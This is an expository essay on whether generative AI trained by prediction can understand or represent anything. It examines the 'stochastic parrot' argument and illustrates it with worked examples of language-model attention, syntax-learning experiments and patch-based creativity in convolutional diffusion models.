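# Prediction from Surrounding Elements and the Case Against Cognition in Generative AI

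## The argument that prediction is not cognition

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce text, images, sound or video. Most of them learn by prediction. In training, a system guesses a missing part of a text or picture, and the training procedure corrects it slightly, over and over, until its guesses improve. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many linguists, philosophers and computer scientists conclude that a system trained this way has learned only how words or pixels tend to go together, so it neither understands what it produces nor thinks about it. Their opponents answer that predicting human writing well takes much more than knowing which words occur together.

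*The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), begins by quoting Descartes, who could conceive of a machine that imitates speech but not of one that gives a fitting answer to whatever anyone says to it. Current models do roughly what he ruled out. Fluent conversation therefore no longer settles whether a machine thinks, and the debate is now about how it produces its answers.

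In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) grant that language models are a remarkable piece of engineering but argue that they automate "not cognition but language". On their account, a model tracks which words occur together and which tend to follow which, not what is true or what causes what. They also argue that more data and larger models refine this computation without changing its kind. They coin the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which people who rely on such systems accept plausible wording in place of weighing evidence, and feel that they know something without having judged it.

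Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and the best-known defender of this view, describes generative AI in her lecture slides as what results when systems meant for classification or ranking are turned inside out. A program that once scored which of two strings of words was more plausible now supplies the next word. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also objects to the name itself, arguing that it does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. That objection is separate from the argument about prediction, since a system's name does not determine whether it understands anything.

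### How a language model is built

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers, with connections from each layer to the next. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of the connections they came through, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output on. Programmers don't set these connection strengths, called weights, by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them slightly, example by example, in whatever direction reduces the error.

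A network's activations are the numbers its units compute while processing a particular input. They change from one input to the next, whereas the weights, which hold what the model has learnt, stay fixed after training. Activations therefore show how the model handles a given sentence, and much of the experimental evidence in this debate comes from researchers who read or alter them.

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each of which is a word or a fragment of one. The model's context is the set of tokens it can use for a given prediction. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model that receives "To be or not to" might give the highest probability to "be". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability given all the tokens before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). To write a longer text, it adds one token to the context and predicts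 again. Image generators predict other units, such as pixels, and "element" is the general word for any unit a generative model predicts.

Training a chatbot takes two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict tokens in a body of text and code, often trillions of words long. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, and may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training then trains the same network further, using chosen examples of good responses, human rankings of its answers and, for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, training on such steps.

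### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the phrase "stochastic parrots", now shorthand for the sceptical view, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Their main subject was the harm that ever larger language models might do: the energy and money that training consumes, collections of web text too big for anyone to document, and the stereotypes and abuse in that text. They defined a language model as a system trained to predict a token from the tokens before it or, in some designs, from the tokens on both sides.

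"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that language models understand language as part of a warning about wasted research. Models had begun to post record scores on tests meant to measure language understanding, and many researchers had turned to chasing those scores. Bender and colleagues held that no understanding lay behind the results, and gave two grounds. First, when other researchers edited the test questions to remove accidental cues, they found that the models had relied heavily on those cues. Second, Bender and colleagues argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, while the training text supplies only the forms. Bender had already made this argument with Alexander Koller, using the story of an octopus listening in on a telegraph cable. The finding about cues concerns particular models on particular tests, so it might not apply to later models. The argument about form,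 if sound, would apply to any model trained on text alone, however high its scores.

Bender and colleagues call the text that language models produce only "seemingly coherent", because in their view the reader supplies the coherence. Their example comes from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Given a short prompt about a Russian mercenary group, it produced a string of questions and answers, including a long and detailed biography of the group's leader. People who talk to each other share common ground, intend to convey something and form a picture of what the other person has in mind. They bring the same habits to reading, and find an intention in the text whether or not anyone had one. On this account, a language model joins pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a model a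 "stochastic parrot" because "stochastic" means governed by chance and a parrot repeats sounds that it does not understand.

This explains how readers could be fooled but gives no reason to think that they are. For that, the paper relies on the further claim that the model cannot have acquired any picture of the world or of the reader, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Critics most often attack this inference from what the training lacked to what the trained model must lack.

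The phrase "stochastic parrots" soon spread independently of the paper. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post looking back over the five years since, Bender (2026) recalls watching it spread on social media, at first out of a linguist's curiosity about how a new coinage fares. According to the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, nobody ever defined the charge clearly, so it is refuted on some readings and holds on others. A note to the essay reports that Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, does not count "AI systems" as stochastic parrots and defends the phrase partly as a guard against treating machines as people. Because its meaning shifts, the slogan is harder to test than an argument with numbered premises.

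### The prediction argument

(P1) Developers train generative models only to predict elements from the elements around them.

(P2) A system trained only in that way picks up only how elements go together.

(P3) A system that has picked up only how elements go together does not understand, represent or think about anything.

(C) So generative models do not understand, represent or think about anything.

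By P1, every generative model was trained only to predict. By P2, it has therefore learned only how elements go together, and by P3, it does not understand, represent or think. This argument has the form "every A is a B, every B is a C, no C is a D, so no A is a D", which is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. People on both sides forget that a false premise would remove this support for the conclusion but would not show that any model thinks.

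A defender of the argument may read "how elements go together" narrowly or broadly, but must read it the same way in P2 and P3. The meaning can easily shift between them. Suppose two programs learn to predict a long list of high-tide times at one harbour. The first stores the fact that an entry near 6.20 usually comes before an entry near 18.45. The second arrives at equations that match the motions of the moon and the sun, and calculates each time from those. On the narrow reading, only the first program has learnt merely how the entries go together. On the broad reading both have, because the equations also capture the pattern in the list. The narrow reading makes P3 easy to accept, but it turns P2 into a bold claim about what training by prediction can produce. The broad reading makes P2 close to a truism, but P3 then implies that even a program with the moon's motion in its equations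 lacks representation.

P1 fits the models of the 2021 paper fairly well, since they were all trained to predict strings, but it leaves out the post-training that present-day chatbots receive. A defender can restrict the conclusion to base models or maintain that post-training changes nothing relevant to the argument. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take the second position. They write that training on human ratings adjusts a model's statistical tendencies without giving it goals of its own, and that search tools and external memory make its answers look more reliable without adding any capacity to form beliefs. On their view, even if P1 is false as stated, a similar premise would still support the conclusion.

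The argument depends more heavily on P2. Millière and Buckner divide the evidence about language models into facts that hold before training, such as the network's design and the task it will learn, and facts about the trained model, such as its behaviour and internal workings. P2 is a claim about the trained model based on facts of the first kind. Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for a closely related inference, that because pre-training minimises errors in predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all that a model does. Yet they also allow that some limits can be known before training. Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to compute, sets provable bounds on what a network of a given design can compute. P2 is therefore not obviously mistaken, but it needs support from a comparably strong argument or from an examination of trained models.

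Quattrociocchi and colleagues support this argument with a formal description of text generation. Each token in the vocabulary is a point in a graph, with arrows between the points and a probability on each arrow. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the context so far. The software picks one, moves to that point, and repeats the process with the longer context, so an answer is a random walk across the graph. They infer that nothing in the process directs the walk towards truth, and that an apparent conclusion is only the point where the walk stops.

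The picture describes the output accurately, but it does not show that the network lacks cognition. The probabilities on the arrows depend on the entire context, so two walks that reach the same word may continue differently, and the graph does not show how the network gets from a context to its probabilities. An observer could also describe a chess champion's games as a walk from position to position, with a probability for each move, but that would not be evidence that she plays without a plan. To find out whether anything inside a language model distinguishes true continuations from false ones, researchers would have to examine its activations.

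In the rest of their case, they compare human judgment with a model's output at seven stages and identify a "fault line" at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition (the monitoring of one's own uncertainty) and value. For example, a transcript contains no tone of voice, so a model may take "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, where a person in the room would hear a threat. Several of these differences have little to do with prediction, since a system that learnt from text by a different method would also lack a body, emotions and anything at stake. Only the claims about causality and metacognition bear on P2, because they concern what models have failed to learn in training. The authors report no experiments of their own on these points but cite earlier ones, including a finding that models performed much worse when they had to reason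 about unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. They also call for tests of whether a model's conclusions follow changes in causes or merely surface associations. Such tests could come out either way, so this part of their case is a prediction about experiments, which the training task alone does not settle.

### What the argument denies

P3 denies understanding, representation and thought together, though each needs separate treatment, and a denial of cognition is often added. To understand a sentence or a subject is to grasp what it means or how its parts fit together, well enough to deal with new cases. Representation requires less. A system represents something when it has an internal state that carries information about that thing, uses the state because it carries that information, and can be wrong. A self-parking car steers by an internal estimate of its distance from the kerb, and the estimate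 is sometimes wrong, but few people would say that the car understands parking. Thought covers what a system does with such states: judging, believing, drawing one conclusion from another. "Cognition" is the loose general term for activity of this kind.

The prediction argument does not concern consciousness, which is whether a system feels or experiences anything. Millière and Buckner point out that many philosophers and cognitive scientists think much human reasoning is unconscious. If those researchers are right, finding that a machine reasons would not show that it is conscious. A lack of experiences would also not show that the machine represents nothing.

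Distinguishing these denials also shows how much each sceptic is claiming. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but says that seeming to understand language is not the same as understanding it "as humans do". That is a much weaker denial than P3. It is compatible with a model having some other kind of understanding, or having internal representations of numbers and shapes without any understanding. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that language models form beliefs or operate on representations of the world, which requires something close to the full strength of P3. A single well-supported case of representation in a system trained only to predict would count against their claim but not against the Yale Review's.

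## Predicting a word from the words around it

According to premise P2, a system trained only to predict elements learns only how those elements occur together. For text, the strength of this premise depends on which words the model uses to make a prediction. It could use only the word next to the gap, or everything back to the start of the document. The difference matters in a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet ___". The next word should be "are", to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". A worked example with invented numbers shows how successive kinds of language model handle this phrase.

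### Word pairs

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, Shannon (1948) produced a series of imitations of English, each using more of the language's statistics than the one before. He began by choosing among the 26 letters and a space with equal probability, which gave gibberish. Choosing each letter according to the two before it gave pronounceable non-words such as "grocid" and "pondenome". He then switched to whole words. In his last sample, each word depends only on the word before it, and part of it reads "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

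Anyone can produce such text with a few books by picking a word, opening a book at random, reading until that word appears, copying down the word after it, and repeating the process with the new word. Shannon noticed that his samples stayed plausible over about twice the range he had built into them, so that samples based on word pairs contained plausible runs of four words or more. He set meaning aside at the start as irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting a message.

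A word-pair model turns this procedure into a formula:

P(next word | previous word) = (times the pair occurs) / (times the previous word occurs)

Suppose that "cabinet" occurs four times in the training text, followed three times by "is" and once by "are". After "cabinet", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.75 and "are" 0.25. This model predicts from adjacent words in the most literal sense. It uses only the last word, so it gives the same probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet" as after "The cabinet".

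Counting longer sequences would include "keys", but the table soon becomes impossible to fill. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, puts the vocabulary of a model limited to simple English at about 10,000 tokens. That allows 100 million pairs and 10²⁰ sequences of five, nearly all of which never occur in any text. Inserting "old oak" before "cabinet" would also push "keys" back out of a five-word window. Yet distant words clearly help with prediction. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon estimated that English is roughly 75 per cent redundant, meaning that the patterns of the language determine about that much of a text. He thought the figure might be higher if structure across paragraphs and chapters were included.

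### The loss

Training needs a measure of how bad each prediction was. For language models this is usually the following quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log P(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the actual token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. If "The keys to the cabinet" is followed by "are", the word-pair model's loss at "are" is −log 0.25, or 1.39.

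Pietsch gives the more general formula, cross-entropy, L = −Σᵢ p(i) log q(i), where q(i) is the probability the model assigns to token i and p(i) is its true probability in that training example. Since p(i) is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other, the sum reduces to −log q(i) for that token. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the losses over a whole text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that text.

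The formula lets a model use any earlier words, and training pushes it towards distant ones whenever they help. Over the four occurrences of "cabinet", the word-pair model has an average loss of 0.56. No other fixed probabilities for "is" and "are" would give a lower loss, because 0.75 and 0.25 match how often each verb occurs. To get below 0.56, a model has to use something earlier in the text that distinguishes the one "are" from the three cases of "is".

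Pietsch also reports that as models grow, the loss on text outside the training set falls in proportion to fixed powers of the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation. This describes how good the predictions become but doesn't establish what a model uses to make them.

### Word vectors

A table of word pairs treats every word as unrelated to every other. If "cupboard is" never occurs in the training text, the table gives "is" a probability of zero after "cupboard", however often "cabinet is" occurs. Word vectors avoid this problem. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and one simple way to make one is to count how often every other word occurs within a few places of that word. "Cabinet" and "cupboard" both occur near "door", "shelf" and "wooden", so their vectors are similar. Later methods start with arbitrary numbers and adjust them until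 each word's vector predicts the word's neighbours well, with much the same result. From the early 2000s, researchers also built neural networks that learned word vectors and next-word probabilities together.

Plural nouns often occur near "these", "many" and "are", while singular nouns often occur near "this", "a" and "is". Vectors learned from these neighbouring words can therefore contain information about grammatical number, even though nobody labelled the nouns as singular or plural. For the worked example, suppose that one entry in the vector is +1 for the plural "keys" and −1 for the singular "cabinet". A real vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, and information about number may be spread over many of them.

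A model with word vectors can predict "is" after "cupboard" even if that pair never appeared in its training text, because the vector for "cupboard" is similar to those of words that did appear before "is". The model learns the vectors from co-occurrence, but the prediction does not depend on a record of which words appeared next to each other.

Fixed vectors still leave two problems, ambiguity and word order. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with "bat", whose vector has to cover both the animal and the piece of sports equipment until the context settles which one the writer meant. Word order matters because "the keys to the cabinet" and "the cabinet to the keys" contain the same words, and so the same vectors, but have different subjects. A model needs to combine the vectors in a way that depends on how the words relate to one another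 in the sentence.

### Attention

Recurrent neural networks, the leading design until 2017, process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it in a vector of fixed size. The drawback, as Keller and Eisenmann explain, is that by the later chapters of a novel, the network has had to compress or overwrite what it stored from the early ones. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, instead keeps a separate vector for each token and lets each token draw directly on the others through an operation called attention.

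Attention works in three steps. First, the network computes three new vectors from each token's current vector, using weights that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. (This "key" is a technical term and has nothing to do with the keys to the cabinet.) The query of the token in hand is multiplied, entry by entry, with the key of each token in the context, and the products are summed to give a score. Second, the network turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Third, it adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In symbols, for a query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ:

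score: sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

weight: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

output: Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by √d keeps vectors with many entries from producing extreme scores. The same calculation for all tokens at once is Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, where "softmax" is the second step.

In "The keys to the cabinet ___", the model makes its prediction at the last token, "cabinet". If we ignore the small words and assume scores of 2 for "keys" and 0 for "cabinet", the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. With plural as +1 and singular as −1, the weighted sum is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If the model then uses 0.76 as its score for "are" and −0.76 as its score for "is", applying softmax to these scores gives "are" a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20.

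The same calculation gives very different results with other scores:

| Invented model | Probability of "are" | Loss if the text has "are" |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Attention, equal scores for both nouns | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Attention, score of 2 for "cabinet" and 0 for "keys" | 0.18 | 1.72 |
| Attention, score of 2 for "keys" and 0 for "cabinet" | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Attention can therefore implement agreement with the nearest noun as easily as agreement with the subject. It makes distant words available, and training determines which of them affect the prediction. A model that starts with equal scores has a loss of 0.69 here. Slightly raising the score for "keys" lowers the loss, so training on this example adjusts the weights to raise that score. If the model learns to favour subjects in general, its prediction also improves for "The key to the cabinets ___", where the same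 scores make the sum −0.76 and give "is" a probability of 0.82.

To favour subjects in general, a model has to tell which noun is the subject. A transformer can do this in stages, because it has many layers and adds information about each token's position. An early layer might mark "cabinet" as part of a phrase that begins with "to", and a later layer can use that mark. Each layer also runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Millière and Buckner note that different heads can specialise in different relations, such as the link between subject and verb or between a pronoun and its noun. At the end, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, not just for two verbs, and applies softmax to all the scores. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000.

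Pietsch argues that this kind of training amounts to a method of inference that philosophers of science have discussed since the Middle Ages. An experimenter changes one circumstance at a time and observes whether the outcome changes. A large body of text contains many such comparisons. Changing "keys" to "key" changes the verb, but changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" does not, so the verb depends on the first noun. Pietsch concludes that language models learn causal and definitional structure in text, and that with suitable training text this structure matches relations in the world. His philosophical analysis of models' training and design shows how a model could learn which words matter, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model has done so.

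### Chomsky's objection to statistical models

The linguist Noam Chomsky doubted in 1957 that any statistical model could capture grammar. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense, with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is ungrammatical. Millière and Buckner recount his argument that a statistical model might score both strings as equally remote from English, because neither resembles anything people write. Chomsky concluded that being grammatical differs from being frequent. For decades, many linguists held the stronger view that only a formal system of rules could describe a speaker's knowledge of grammar, and that no learner could acquire such a system from data alone.

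The objection succeeds against word-pair models, which multiply the probabilities of successive pairs. If "green ideas" and "ideas green" never occur in the training text, both strings get a probability of zero. The objection is weaker against a model that has learned which words are used in similar ways. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" has the same pattern as "Tired young children sleep soundly", and a model with word vectors can use that resemblance even if none of the word pairs in Chomsky's sentence occur in its training text.

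Researchers now test models on minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single feature, which makes one grammatical and the other not. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" form such a pair. As *Universal Transformers* (2018) explains, Tal Linzen and colleagues proposed subject-verb agreement as a test of whether a model captures sentence structure. They made it harder with "attractors", nouns of the opposite number that stand between the subject and its verb. A next-word model passes an item if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Millière and Buckner report that modern models do well on a wide range of such tests, but warn that a model could pass some of them through a shallow shortcut.

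### Testing which rule a model learns

One way to detect a shortcut is to train a model on text that fits both the shortcut and the real rule, then test it on text where the two give different answers. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, did this with small transformers that they trained from scratch on artificial English. In their agreement task, a phrase often separated the subject from the verb, as in "my zebra by the yak swims", but all the nouns in any one training sentence had the same number, so the verb always agreed with both the subject and the most recent noun. The test used phrases such as "my zebra by the yaks", where agreeing with the subject gives "swims" and agreeing with the nearest noun gives "swim". A model would score 100 per cent if it followed the subject and 0 if it followed the nearest noun.

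With 50,000 training sentences of 120 grammatical types, the models scored close to 100 per cent. Ahuja and colleagues also considered a third possibility, that the models made every verb agree with the first noun. That rule would get all the verbs right in only 33 per cent of the test sentences, and the models did much better. Millière and Buckner describe the experiment as training on text in which subjects and verbs are always adjacent, but the training text did contain separated ones. However, no training sentence distinguished agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun. The experiment therefore shows that the models followed the structural rule when the training data fitted either rule, but not that they could handle separated subjects and verbs without having seen any in training.

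The preference depended on variety in the data. When Ahuja and colleagues used the same number of sentences but only 12 sentence types, the models scored about 50 per cent, showing no preference for either rule. To explain the difference, the team compared grammars using a standard formula, P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar), which gives higher scores to grammars that are simple and fit the data. For the varied text, a grammar built from nested phrases needed 38 rules, while a strictly left-to-right grammar needed 63, and the phrase grammar scored higher overall. For the 12 types, a much cruder grammar, in which any kind of word could follow any other, scored higher than both. The models' behaviour matched the comparison in both cases. Ahuja and colleagues present this as a correlation and do not claim that the models contain such grammars.

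Ahuja and colleagues also compared next-token prediction with four other training tasks, such as predicting only the answer or choosing from a fixed list of labels. They did this across five problems, including turning statements into questions and active sentences into passive ones. Next-token prediction, which sceptics regard as the source of shallowness, was the only task that consistently led models to the structural rule. On two of the problems, however, its average was roughly 75 per cent, with some training runs reaching 100 and others falling well short. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a model gains more from working out how the phrases fit together when it has to predict every token rather than just the answer.

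The shallow rule, based on word order, did not disappear, however. The researchers could isolate one part of a trained model that followed the structural rule and another that followed the shallow one by switching off selected attention heads. Both parts persisted through most of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples consistent only with the structural rule to the question-forming task, they could no longer find a part that followed the shallow rule. A model can therefore give structural answers while still containing the shallow rule, which is a reason to test models on unfamiliar sentences even after they pass a standard test.

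These were small models and artificial sentences, but researchers have run related experiments on ordinary text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that removes from the training text every sentence in which a prepositional phrase, such as "to the cabinet", separates the subject from its verb. Such phrases remain elsewhere, for instance after objects. A learner with a general rule for agreement should be able to combine it with what it has learned about these phrases. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Patil and colleagues removed constructions from training text this way, accuracy on the missing constructions generally fell only modestly.

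Dai and colleagues then looked for the sentences that had made this learning possible. They trained models on English Wikipedia and estimated how much each training sentence contributed to a model's preference for the grammatical member of a minimal pair. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside sentences that contained the construction itself and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the text. New models trained without those sentences typically lost about 12 percentage points more accuracy than models trained without a matched random set. Shared vocabulary did not explain the effect, since removing sentences worded like the test items reduced accuracy less. The influential sentences typically shared parts of the construction's structure 4.7 times as often as the random set did.

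This is evidence that models trained by prediction can generalise from one construction to another based on grammatical structure, though they don't do so reliably. On one kind of question, Dai and colleagues' models chose the grammatical sentence only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and other studies they cite found constructions to which models failed to generalise. The results count against the claim that grammar cannot be learned from data even in principle, but they don't show that all of it can be learned by prediction.

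### The argument from children's limited input

Another of Chomsky's arguments concerns how little language children hear. As Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set it out in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, a learner has to pick the correct generalisation, h₀, from a set of candidates {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}. The sentences a child hears are limited and sometimes misleading, and they fit many of the candidates. Children still arrive at h₀, and it is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could. The conclusion is that children must bring biases specific to language.

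Questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" are the classic case. A child needs to learn to move "will", the main verb's auxiliary, rather than the first auxiliary in the statement. By one estimate that Yang and colleagues cite, sentences that would show which rule is correct make up less than 0.1 per cent of speech to children. Children still follow the structural rule consistently before they are five.

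Millière and Buckner point out that the success of large language models does not refute this argument, because these models train on far more words than any child hears, and on text and code instead of speech. Small models trained on less text offer a fairer comparison. Estimates of what a child hears by the age of five range from about 6 to 60 million words. Yang and colleagues trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Transcribed speech made up about three quarters of each set except the largest. They tested the models on four phenomena that linguists commonly cite to support the argument. Neural models generalised better than chance from only 10 million words, but they improved less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew. Building in three kinds of bias that might help human learners improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four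 phenomena.

Performing better than chance falls well short of what children achieve, and Yang and colleagues caution that tests of children and of models differ too much to compare their scores directly. Their results still weaken the claim that innate grammar is the only possible route to such generalisations. The results don't explain why children learn so efficiently, and some inborn bias, whether specific to language or not, could still be part of the answer.

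### Context on both sides

Some text models also use words that come after the gap. In masked prediction, the training procedure hides some tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the rest. BERT, an early predecessor of today's large language models, learned this way. Given "The ___ to the cabinet are missing", such a model can use "are" to infer that the hidden noun is plural. The attention formula stays the same, except that each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The loss covers only the hidden tokens. Ahuja and colleagues found that models learned the structural rule less reliably from a fill-in-the-gap task than from next-token prediction. Their task hid only selected words and did not let tokens draw on later ones, so the finding does not settle how well models learn grammar from two-sided prediction.

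Text diffusion models write by filling gaps. A diffusion model generates by removing noise step by step, a method more familiar from image generators, and in a common design for text the noise consists of hidden tokens. During training, anywhere from a few tokens to all of them are hidden, and the model learns to restore them. To write, the model starts with every token hidden, fills in some, and then uses those to predict the rest again. It need not fill in words in reading order, so a word need not be predicted from the one before it. For example, the model might choose "cabinet" and "are" first, and then "keys" to fit the verb.

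Only models like Shannon's, in which the neighbouring word determines the probabilities, therefore literally predict from adjacency. A transformer can use any token in its context, and learns from its training text which relations between tokens matter, including grammatical relations that hold at any distance. If P2 means that predictive systems learn only which words stand next to each other, it is false of transformers. A defender of the prediction argument can still say that grammatical relations are only ways in which words go together, but that is the broad reading of P2, which makes P3 much harder to defend.

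## Predicting part of an image from the parts next to it

Small diffusion models built from convolutional networks come much closer than a transformer to predicting each element from its immediate neighbours. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and these models correct each pixel using mostly the pixels around it. Yet they produce images that are far from anything in their training set. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) derived formulas that predict individual images from such models with high accuracy. These models are therefore the best-understood case of prediction from surrounding elements that yields something new.

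### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns from images that the training procedure has deliberately spoiled. The procedure shrinks the pixel values of a training image towards zero and adds random noise to each:

noisy image = √ᾱ × original image + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

The number ᾱ sets how much of the original image remains. At 1 the image is intact, and at 0 it is all noise. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise, averaged over many images and noise levels.

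To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise. The network's prediction gives a direction of change for every pixel, called the score, which points towards images that are more probable at the current noise level. The software takes a small step in that direction, lowers the noise level and repeats.

The best possible prediction has an exact formula. For a noisy image x and training images y₁, y₂ and so on, the best estimate of the original is a weighted average of the training images:

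estimate = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − √ᾱ yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √ᾱ yⱼ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ))

The weights come from a softmax, as in attention. A training image gets more weight the closer its shrunken version is to x. Each step towards a training image therefore raises that image's weight, so the next step moves more strongly towards it. Soon one training image has nearly all the weight, and the process ends in an exact copy of it. A model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce training images. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality must come from a failure to meet the objective, and they try to explain why that failure produces sensible pictures.

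### Patches from different images

Their explanation starts from two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, meaning that the correction to a pixel at each step depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network handles a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

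Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible prediction for a model with these restrictions. With locality, the formula keeps its form, but each pixel has its own weights, based on how well its neighbourhood matches the same part of each training image. The feedback that produces copies still operates, but separately in each region, so the left side of a picture can move towards one training image while the right side moves towards another. With equivariance alone, the model could produce only shifted copies of its training images. Adding locality lets a patch anywhere in the new picture move towards a training patch from any position.

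They also proved that, if the process converges, every pixel in the finished image has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its neighbourhood. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic. For example, if the training set has two images, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods are three pixels by three, a finished image can be any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. Even with only two training images, the number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

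### A row of six pixels

A smaller case shows how a mosaic can be correct everywhere locally and still wrong as a whole. Suppose the training set consists of two rows of black (B) and white (W) pixels, BBBBWW and WWBBBB. Each pixel's neighbourhood is the pixel itself and the one on either side, and the model compares it only with the same position in the training rows. The row WWBBWW is not in the training set, but all of its triples are:

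| Position | Triple in WWBBWW | Training row with the same triple there |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels 1 to 3 | WWB | WWBBBB |
| Pixels 2 to 4 | WBB | WWBBBB |
| Pixels 3 to 5 | BBW | BBBBWW |
| Pixels 4 to 6 | BWW | BBBBWW |

Each end pixel has only one neighbour, and the pair also matches a training row, so the new row satisfies the theorem.

Some invented numbers show how the model could arrive there. Let black be −1 and white +1, and suppose that halfway through, with ᾱ at 0.5, the noisy row is 0.7, 0.5, −0.6, −0.4, 0.2, 0.6. A model that used the whole row would give WWBBBB a weight of 0.76 and BBBBWW a weight of 0.24. It would estimate the fifth pixel at about −0.5, so that pixel would darken and the row would end as a copy of WWBBBB. A local model uses only pixels 4 to 6 to estimate the fifth pixel. It gives BWW a weight of 0.91, so the estimate is about 0.8 and the pixel turns white. The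 second pixel also turns white, because WWB has a weight of 0.97 for pixels 1 to 3, and the row ends as WWBBWW.

This row has two boundaries between colours, but each training row has exactly one. The only other new row that satisfies the theorem, BBBBBB, has none. No triple contains information about how many boundaries the whole row has, so the local model cannot ensure that there is exactly one.

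Kamb and Ganguli explain extra limbs in the same way. Their networks, trained on small pictures of clothing, sometimes produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with more than one toe. The formulas produced the same mistakes when given the same starting noise. In roughly the last third of the process the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so the model completes a leg on one side of the picture without information about how many legs are forming elsewhere.

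Neighbourhoods are wider at earlier steps, which is why the pictures have any overall shape. A pixel also affects its neighbours at one step and they affect theirs at the next, so its influence can spread. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, measured this spread in small convolutional models as mutual information, the amount that one pixel's value reveals about another's. Using a method from physics, they predicted that mutual information between distant pixels would grow as in Brownian motion, the random drift of particles in a fluid. The prediction held for a simple artificial grid and for handwritten digits. Local correction can therefore link distant parts of an image, but only gradually, and the narrow neighbourhoods near the end leave little chance to correct a wrong count.

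### How well the theory fits

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave a trained network and their formulas the same starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. They measured agreement with r², where 1 is a perfect match, and took the median over 100 images. The network in the first four rows below is a ResNet, a plain stack of convolutional layers. The last column gives the network's agreement with the ideal model that only copies training images.

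| Training images | Local theory | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR10 (varied photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR10, network with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

For the ResNets, the local theory did better than the copying model on every test image. This is a demanding test, because the formulas had to predict which picture a network would make from a given patch of noise, not just what its pictures are like on average. However, Kamb and Ganguli could not calculate how large the neighbourhoods should be at each noise level, so they chose the sizes that best matched the trained networks' predictions.

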